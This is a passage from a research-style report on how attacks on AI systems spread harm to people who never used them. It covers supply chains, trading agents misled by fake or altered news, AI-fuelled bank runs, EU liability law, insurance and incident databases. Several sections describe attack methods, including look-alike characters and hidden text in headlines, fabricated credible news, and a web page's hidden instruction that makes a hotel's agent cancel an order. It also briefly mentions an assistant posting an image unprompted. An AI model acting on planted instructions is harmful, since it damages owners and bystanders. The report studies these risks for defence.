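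Economists have measured some of these effects after attacks that did not involve AI. The evidence on attacks against AI systems consists mostly of simulations, surveys and scenarios.

### Losses that pass to customers and suppliers

In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya disabled computers at companies around the world. The attack did not involve AI. *Pirates without borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023) found that the damage spread from the companies NotPetya hit to their customers, which amplified the initial drop in profits four-fold.

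Customers with few alternative suppliers lost the most. In a 2020 draft, Crosignani and colleagues also report larger losses where the supplier made specialised products. Many customers used their own cash and borrowed from banks, which helped them maintain investment and employment. Some effects lasted because companies changed trading partners.

The four-fold figure concerns customers of the company under attack, whereas the laundry is a supplier. But Gofman (2020), in slides discussing *Pirates without Borders*, points out that a company in trouble also buys less from its suppliers. It may also demand credit from them, and its computer systems may be linked to theirs. If suppliers are affected like the customers in the study, a laundry that serves 30 hotels could probably survive losing one, while a laundry that depends on one hotel might close.

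Much of this should carry over to attacks on AI systems. A factory that runs out of parts loses the same amount whether malware or a deceived agent stopped the delivery. The four-fold figure carries over much less well. NotPetya stopped whole companies from working, whereas a hijacked purchasing agent may make one bad decision while the staff keep working as usual. Crosignani and colleagues also studied the most damaging cyberattack up to then, so their result would be a poor estimate for an average attack.

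### A price fall that lasted minutes

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP) and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. This attack did not involve a language model either. Foxman and Phillips report that the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell by 0.8%, from about 1,576 to nearly 1,563. *With one false tweet, Hack Crash led to real panic* (Gambini, 2015) puts the fall at more than $136 billion. AP declared the tweet false at 1:12 p.m., according to its report in The Washington Times (2013), and share prices quickly recovered.

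The $136 billion is the fall in the total market value of the shares in the index, most of which nobody sold that afternoon. An investor who sold at the bottom would have received about $80 less for shares that were worth $10,000 a few minutes earlier. Whoever bought those shares would have gained about $80 when the price recovered. The lasting effect was therefore a transfer from some traders to others, and it was much smaller than $136 billion.

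Some of the sellers may not have read the tweet. Many investors place stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once its price drops to a chosen level, so a false story can cost them money without deceiving them. Other automated traders made the fall in prices worse by withdrawing from the market. Dennis Dick, a trader quoted by Carrier Management (2013), complained that high-frequency traders cancel their orders "on even one little tweet". With fewer buyers, each sale pushes the price down further.

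AI systems that read the news could react just as fast, but prices might not recover as quickly. The White House could disprove that story in minutes, while a false claim about a small company's accounts might take weeks to disprove, and somebody may profit in the meantime. The University of Colorado (2025) describes a fake report about the company Farmland Partners, written by people who had already bet that its share price would fall.

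### Trading systems that read false news

In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) built a trading program that combines price forecasts with a language model's reading of headlines. Starting with an imaginary $1 million, the program earned 19.2% when tested on 14 months of real prices for ten large US companies. They then altered the headlines about one company on one day, in ways a human reader can't see, and reran the whole period. They did this about 8,000 times to cover every company, day and type of alteration.

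Replacing letters in the company's name with look-alikes stopped the model from recognising the company in 99% of headlines and cut the final return by an average of 3.7 percentage points. Hidden negative text cut it by 3.2 points. Altering one day's headlines can have such a large effect because a changed trade also changes what the program can afford to buy later. But the result depends heavily on luck. Altering the headlines about Tesla on 28 February 2024 cut the return by 17.7 points, while altering those about Nvidia a day later raised it by 4.6 points.

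If an investment fund used this program, the fund's savers would not be using it themselves. For a saver with £10,000 invested, the average look-alike attack would reduce the gain from about £1,920 to £1,555. Rizvani and colleagues note that the program stays profitable, so its owners would probably not notice the attack. The savers would be even less likely to notice.

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested false news with nothing hidden in it. Their GPT-4o-mini agent decided whether to buy, sell or hold 15 US stocks. Fabricated news changed 62% of its decisions, compared with 14% for text written to override its instructions. A trading agent is supposed to act on news, so a false headline can change its decisions without containing any instructions. The agent responded to how credible an item looked. When the researchers removed the signs of credibility from one successful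 item, the same claim had no effect.

Using a stronger model helped only partly. In a smaller set of tests, GPT-5 changed its decision 45% of the time, about as often as the older GPT-4o.

These rates give little indication of how much money was gained or lost. In a two-month simulation with $10,000 accounts, a single false news item left the agent slightly better off on average, by $30 if the news was good and $125 if it was bad. Repeated false good news left it $1,309 better off on average, but most of that gain came from one company, Micron, and the average without it was $590. Repeated false bad news cost the agent an average of $309.

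The market happened to rise during those two months, so an agent tricked into buying benefited. The false good news still exposed it to larger falls along the way.

Many fake stories also fail to change a trade. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes an experiment in which software wrote fake financial news for an AI trading agent and refined it using the agent's reactions. About 69% of the items reached the agent's decision, but only 26.7% changed the trade. The paper also describes an experiment in which AI agents that set prices changed those prices after a rival altered how market data was presented, even though the numbers were the same. If a shop used such an agent, customers who had never heard of it could pay more.

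The studies by Rizvani and colleagues and by Wang and Saxena both used historical prices, which the simulated trades could not affect. Their results are modelled losses to the owner of one account, so they can't show how a manipulated trading agent would affect other investors.

### Rumours and withdrawals

Banks lend out most of the money that people deposit, so they cannot repay everyone at once. Silicon Valley Bank, a US bank with heavy losses on its bonds, collapsed in March 2023 after customers withdrew $42 billion in 24 hours. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) cites research that identified 22 banks with run-like withdrawals that month, and other research that found Twitter helped set off the run on Silicon Valley Bank. AI did not cause these withdrawals, and Silicon Valley Bank's losses were real.

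Savers who move their money to another bank still have it, so lasting damage begins only if they pay penalties or their old bank fails. According to the IMF's *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024), a bank facing slow withdrawals can look for other funding or sell assets, but fast withdrawals may make it fail before it can do either. If the building society in the earlier example failed, its staff and people waiting for a mortgage would also suffer.

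Two British firms, Say No to Disinfo and Fenimore Harper, showed people AI-generated content suggesting that their money was unsafe. Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025) reports their estimate that £10 of social media advertising could move up to £1 million in deposits. It also quotes the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, as warning that generative AI could help malicious actors cause flash crashes and bank runs.

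Tech Monitor gives more detail. Of 500 UK residents, 33.6% said they were extremely likely to move their money and 27.2% somewhat likely.

The firms projected that 1,000 advertisements would lead at least 405 people to withdraw an average balance of £8,267, or £3.3 million in total.

That is more people than the 336 in 1,000 who called themselves extremely likely to act, so the projection assumes that almost everyone who said they would move their money would do so. Moving money takes much more effort than telling a pollster you would. If 1% of the 1,000 did so, the total would be about £83,000. The OECD's *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025) sensibly classifies the study as a hazard rather than an incident, because no run took place.

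*Bank Run, Interrupted* describes a similar survey of 1,200 people in the US in March 2025. Participants imagined that they held uninsured deposits and had just seen a viral post about a run on a different bank. Some then read a message from their own bank, the president or the head of the central bank, and everyone said whether they would withdraw their money. The study compared these answers with those of customers simulated by a language model, then modelled how withdrawals might spread through a network of 600 people.

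Direct, personal messages from the bank substantially reduced people's intention to withdraw their money. This supports the earlier suggestion that a prompt denial from the building society would help. However, the survey measured only intentions, and the study simulated the spread between customers.

### Many firms relying on one model

The customers in these surveys make their own decisions, whereas Fintech Takes imagines a bank whose large depositors have all told AI agents to minimise the risk of loss. The agents share a model and read the same bad news, so each moves its owner's money and together they cause a run, though none has malfunctioned. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) makes the same point, that agents that behave well individually can produce bad results as a group. One of its researchers, Sophia Kazinnik, calls for updated stress tests.

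An attack could set off such a run. PYMNTS's *The Next Bank Run May Start With an AI Hack* describes a scenario in which criminals take over accounts or make balances appear wrong, and both customers and automated agents withdraw money in response. Neither scenario includes an estimate of how many deposits agents control, though that number would largely determine the damage.

Using different models may not prevent a shared reaction. Wang and Saxena gave the same false news to four models from three companies, and it changed between 46% and 72% of their decisions. They had picked items that worked well on one of the models, so typical false news would probably change fewer decisions.

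In Wang and Saxena's simulation, each false item led an agent to commit about $16,000. If 10,000 agents reacted alike, they would place $160 million of orders in the same direction. That would barely affect the share price of a company the size of Apple, but it could move a small company's price a lot. The researchers argue that such herding could cause a crash, but they did not measure it and do not know how many such agents exist.

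How a company arranges its agents may matter more than which model it buys. When three analyst agents reported to a coordinator, which passed a summary to the trader, false news changed 9% of decisions, compared with 75% for a single agent. When the three analysts debated with one another instead, false news changed 74% of decisions, because the analysts tended to end up agreeing.

Shared dependence also worries researchers who study critical infrastructure, such as electricity, water and hospitals. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 226 sources on advanced AI in these sectors. Only 23 covered how failures spread between systems, compared with 157 on new abilities for attackers and defenders. These counts reflect what researchers have written about, not how often attacks or failures happen. Thapa and colleagues consider it plausible that one compromised model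 could affect many operators at once, but they call the evidence sparse.

In one illustrative scenario, an electricity company uses an AI assistant that reads manuals and incident reports. An attacker corrupts one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. A tired operator accepts the recommendation during an emergency, which puts more strain on neighbouring parts of the grid. Other tools then reuse the same false information, which delays the repair.

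Households that lost power would lose goods, such as spoiled food, as well as money, even though they don't use the assistant. The scenario depends on the operator accepting the recommendation, so the company could prevent this outcome by limiting what the assistant may recommend or by keeping a manual procedure ready. Thapa and colleagues advise operators to measure how long a failure lasts before somebody contains it, since an accurate alarm is of little use if nobody can act on it.

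### Who pays for a defence

In economics, an externality is a cost that falls on someone outside a transaction. The building society's savers have no contract with the news site or its AI supplier, so they can't demand a safer model. They also can't take their business elsewhere, because they were never customers.

In the earlier worked example, having an editor check alarming reports reduced the savers' expected losses by £6,750 a year. Suppose the check costs the site £4,000 a year, another invented figure. The check is worth having, but the site pays for it and the savers receive the whole benefit. The site might pay anyway to protect its reputation. The hotel has less reason to, because hardly anybody would hear about the laundry's cancelled order.

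If the law required the site to compensate the savers, spending £4,000 to avoid £6,750 in claims would make sense.

### What EU product liability law gives a bystander

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets rules on compensation for damage from defective products. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from 9 December. The directive therefore does not cover the earlier incidents at Cline, Drift and Instagram.

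The law gives a right to compensation to any natural person harmed by a defective product, even if they never bought or used it. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product, and the company that develops it counts as the manufacturer. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Several rules especially help victims of an attack. A security weakness can make a product defective, and the manufacturer is no less liable because an attacker also contributed to the damage. The manufacturer can't use contract terms to limit what it owes the injured person, and a court can order it to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely, although the manufacturer can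 try to rebut the presumption.

In the directive's introduction, the European Union states that purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. The directive compensates only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Compensation includes money lost as a result of these harms, such as the wages of an injured person who can't work.

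This is how the rules would probably apply to some hypothetical cases in the EU:

| Harm to a non-user | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A defective AI medical device, altered by an attacker, injures a patient who then misses work | Yes, including lost wages |
| A hijacked assistant permanently deletes a relative's family photographs | Yes, if the loss has a material value or national law compensates for distress |
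| A saver pays a penalty after reading a false report | No, the loss is purely financial |
| The laundry loses the hotel's order | No, the loss is purely financial, and a company can't claim |
| A cheating applicant takes an honest applicant's interview | No, a lost opportunity is not on the list |
| An accountant's assistant leaks a client's tax return | No, but data protection law may apply |

So the directive leaves out most of the economic harms in this chain. The saver has a further problem, because the harm came from the content of a news report and the directive does not count information as a product. People can still bring claims under other national laws, but they would often have to prove fault.

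Even a covered claim could fail if a court decides that the product was not "defective". A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. No developer can yet make a language model fully resistant to prompt injection, so courts will have to decide how much resistance people are entitled to expect, and whether a manufacturer should have limited what the model could do.

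### What insurance can and can't cover

Liability insurance pays what the policyholder legally owes. If the saver has no claim against the news site, the site's insurer owes the saver nothing. The laundry could insure its own income, but it would be paying for a risk the hotel created.

Shared models also make AI failures harder to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of making a £100,000 claim. It expects to pay £1 million a year, and if the companies fail independently, it will almost never pay more than £2.5 million. If they all use one model and fail together, the average is the same, but the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and £100 million in the other. An insurer that could not survive a £100 million loss would have to charge more, limit its cover or refuse to insure AI failures.

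## Expert surveys, incident databases and company disclosures

To price its cover, an insurer has to estimate how often attacks on AI systems will hurt people and how badly. Hardly anyone has measured a whole chain of impacts, so the insurer might ask experts, count incidents in public databases or read what companies tell their investors. These sources can all help, but each leaves out part of the chain.

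### What 272 experts expected

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times. Before the second and third rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and the reasons for them. Of the original panel, 214 people completed every round.

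The researchers divided AI risk into 24 types. For each type they knew about, the experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion.

Three of the types are especially relevant here: attacks on AI systems, disinformation and surveillance, and fraud. The first involves a compromise, while the other two usually involve abuse. On average, the experts gave each of the three a 5% to 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if companies and governments took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. They expected more harm without such precautions, but even then none of the three was among the five most severe risks. Those five included false information that AI systems spread without anyone intending to deceive,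 with a 12.8% chance of catastrophe, and the use of AI for cyberattacks and weapons, with a 21% chance.

These figures are easy to misread, because two experts who gave a risk the same rating may have been imagining very different kinds of harm. One participant argued that AI-enabled scams had already reached the catastrophic level, since a huge number of ordinary losses added up to more than $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. Another gave fraud a 5% chance of causing severe harm, one level below catastrophic, and imagined criminals using AI to manipulate somebody with privileged access to a hospital or the electricity grid.

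The 24 types also put different links of the chain in separate categories. The attack on the financial news site could count as an attack on an AI system, as false information or as disinformation, depending on which link an expert has in mind. Nobody asked the experts how often one type of risk leads to another, so their answers don't provide the conditional probabilities needed for an estimate of the whole chain.

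### Being open to attack and suffering the harm

The experts also rated how vulnerable seven groups were to each risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. The group closest to non-users is "affected stakeholders", the people and organisations that AI decisions or outputs affect indirectly. This group and AI users received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Companies that supply computing power and data mostly received a 2.

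MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's website, divides vulnerability into exposure, which is how much a group interacts with or depends on AI systems, and sensitivity, which is how much harm the group would suffer if something went wrong.

One participant disagreed with the panel's view that AI users were highly vulnerable to attacks on AI systems. This person argued that users would suffer the harm, but that the developers and the companies running the systems are the ones open to attack.

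The objection is even stronger for non-users. The laundry has no AI system to attack, so its exposure is low, but it could go out of business if the hotel's AI agent cancels its order. A single score doesn't show this difference, and the two businesses need different protection. The hotel can restrict what its agent does, while the laundry can ask for a contract with a month's notice.

Another participant wanted an extra group for people affected by an AI-enabled service, such as someone who doesn't get a loan and "is not the AI user". The existing group "Affected stakeholders" seems to cover this person already. But the AI Security Map has no row for a non-user who is refused a loan, so this kind of victim is evidently easy to overlook.

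For nearly every risk, the experts held the developers of general-purpose AI most responsible, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies. They assigned affected stakeholders only minimal to moderate responsibility. One participant disagreed about attacks, putting the main responsibility on the company that deploys a model, because the weakness lies in the whole system and no system can be expected to secure itself. The Cline and Instagram cases support this view, since the most reliable fixes in both were to ordinary software that the companies controlled.

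The experts considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors and gave lower ratings to accommodation and food services. The hotel would fall into one of the sectors that worried them least. However, a sector's rating is a poor guide to the risks for outsiders who depend on it. The hotel's category also includes civil society organisations, and one participant pointed out that a cyberattack on the Red Cross in 2022 had compromised the personal data of more than 515,000 vulnerable people.

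### When experts share their sources

The Delphi method keeps answers anonymous so that experts don't defer to a famous colleague. But the participants read the same comments between rounds, and many probably follow the same news and research, so an error in a widely read report can bias all their answers in the same direction.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If *n* experts are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is as reliable as that of this many independent experts:

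*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

In the Delphi study, 103 people said they had expertise in attacks on AI systems. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, a figure invented for illustration, their combined judgment would be about as reliable as that of three experts whose errors were uncorrelated.

The study's confidence intervals don't account for this. The interval for AI-enabled cyberattacks and weapons, for example, runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. It shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but doesn't cover errors they might all share.

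The selection of respondents is another problem. Of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey, and others volunteered. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be unusually worried about AI. They also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy do. The ranking of risks is therefore probably more useful than the percentages.

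### Coding 1,901 incidents

Incident databases record events that have already happened, so they depend less on predictions. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares 9,001 incidents from three public databases with the filings of 328 companies. US securities law requires companies to describe any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important. For 1,901 incidents, at least one company involved had made suitable filings both before and after the incident.

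Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 read the records and linked articles for each incident and supported every label with a quotation. On 100 incidents, its labels closely matched a human coder's, with an agreement score of 0.92 (1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce). A smaller model recoded a tenth of the incidents, and its labels for who was harmed matched somewhat less closely, with scores of 0.76 to 0.83.

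The coding rules allow one label for whoever was "most directly harmed": an individual, a group, an organisation, society, nature or some other living entity. No label records whether the victims used the system, so the study can't show how many incidents hurt non-users. For example, five police officers hit by a Tesla on Autopilot would count as a group, and so do the Snapchat users who were alarmed when the app's AI assistant posted an image on its own. Allmendinger and colleagues cite earlier research on generative AI, which found that the people harmed are often not the system's users.

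Each incident also gets only one type of risk and one place where the harm first arose. In the Instagram case, the labels record a group of account holders and an attack on an AI system, but not the people whose private messages the attackers may have read. In the building society case, a coder would have to choose between the attack on the news site's model and the false report it produced.

Coders who record only the last link, by contrast, can miss the connection to AI. A bank regulator might list the building society's trouble as a sudden withdrawal of deposits, and a police force might list a stolen password as ordinary fraud. Anyone who later searched those records for AI would find neither case.

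### What companies told investors

For half of the 1,901 incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand and did not do so in its next regular filing. The share depended heavily on the kind of harm:

| Kind of incident | Risk type not disclosed before or after |
|---|---|
| System failures, including errors and attacks | 33% |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 42% |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 97% |
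| Damage to the information people share | 100% |

Whether companies left out the risk type also depended on who was harmed. They left it out in 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53% of those that harmed groups and 78% of those that harmed society.

Allmendinger and colleagues argue that companies tend to disclose a harm in their filings once it costs them money. This would explain the figure for fraud. When criminals run deepfake advertisements on Facebook, the victims lose money, but the platform usually doesn't. It would also explain the study's example of independent Turkish news sites, which lost 60% to 80% of their traffic after Google changed its search algorithms. Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not mention that type of risk in its filings before or after. However, the researchers could see only what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost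 them, so they can't confirm the explanation.

"Disclosed" is a generous term, because an incident counts if the filing mentions its type of risk. Alphabet covers several types in a single sentence about what its AI work "may give rise to". Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 of the 1,901 cases.

Companies also did not usually add a risk because they had just experienced it. Of the 972 times a company began to disclose a type of risk, only 6% came within a year of a similar incident at that company. Most came after the release of ChatGPT, when many companies started to write about AI. Filings are therefore better evidence of what companies generally say about AI than of what has gone wrong at a particular company.

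In January 2026, Meta warned investors about prompt injection and problems with AI agents. On 30 April, about two weeks after the Instagram attacks began, its next filing extended the warning to people who use AI agents. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the filing did not acknowledge that the risk had materialised, though by Meta's account it did not discover the attacks until a month after the filing.

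### Incidents that never reach a database

The three databases depend on press coverage, which favours large companies in English-speaking countries. Five companies account for 76% of the 1,901 incidents. Requiring US filings also excludes private companies such as OpenAI. Malicious use makes up 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901, largely because many records of malicious use don't name the company behind the AI system.

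Many victims also never learn that an AI system was involved. The laundry sees an ordinary cancellation and the honest job applicant an ordinary rejection, so neither has a reason to call a journalist. The hotel and the employer may not know of the AI system's role either.

Suppose that in a hypothetical year there are 1,000 quiet cases like the laundry's and the press reports 1% of them, while 20 chatbots say something outrageous in public and the press reports 90% of those. A database built from press reports would contain 10 quiet cases and 18 public ones. A reader would conclude that public cases were nearly twice as common, when quiet cases were 50 times as common.

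The delay between the start of harm and the date in the database gives some idea of how long harm can stay hidden. Among incidents with both dates, the median delay was 117 days, and for a quarter of them it was at least 485 days. These figures cover only incidents that somebody eventually noticed. The records don't show when the harm began for more than half of the 9,001 incidents.

Databases can also include harm that didn't happen. The OECD's monitor, which supplied 6,129 of the 9,001 incidents, listed Zscaler's payment tests as financial losses. Allmendinger and colleagues used a model to remove reports without actual harm, but at that stage the model was given only a summary, so a report could get through if its summary was wrong. The later coding used the full articles and could still mark an incident as having harmed nobody.

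### What a record would need to keep

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) sets out an agenda based on interviews with leaders in industry, government and civil society, followed by a workshop. It calls for methods that connect AI capabilities to their later effects on cybersecurity and society. These methods would be particularly useful for abuse, where the provider of the model may never see the victim.

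Such methods are not among the agenda's top ten priorities, but a trusted system for sharing information about incidents ranks second. Some authors work for companies that sell security testing or monitoring for AI, and they disclose that the recommendations could expand the market for those services. This possible conflict of interest is less of a concern for shared incident records than for the calls for more testing and auditing.

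To preserve a chain, a record would need a separate entry for each link instead of one set of labels for the whole incident. For the attack on the hotel, it might look like this:

| Link | Who was affected | Evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent follows a hidden instruction | The hotel, a user | The agent's log and a copy of the web page | Who planted the text |
| The agent cancels the order | The laundry, a non-user | The cancellation email | Whether anyone at the hotel saw it |
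| The laundry loses income | The laundry | Its accounts | How much other customers made up |
| The laundry lays off two people | Two workers, both non-users | The laundry's explanation | Whether it would have laid them off anyway |

Each link would also need its own date, and the record should show which property the system lost or whether someone abused an intact system. Where no harm is recorded, the entry should show whether nobody was harmed or nobody checked. If an account changes, as Cline's did, the database should keep the old version too.

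Coders could already do some of this with the rules that Allmendinger and colleagues published, which cover who supplied the component that failed, whether somebody misused the system, and whether a person reviewed its action before it took effect. Coders could answer these questions for every link, but the answers would still depend on what somebody had found out, so the hotel would have to tell the laundry what its own agent had done.

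Databases would also need to include attacks that could have harmed an outsider but didn't. If an employee notices the cancellation and restores the order within an hour, the laundry loses nothing and no newspaper will write about it. But without such cases, nobody can calculate how often a hijacked agent harms an outsider, or which precautions prevent that harm.
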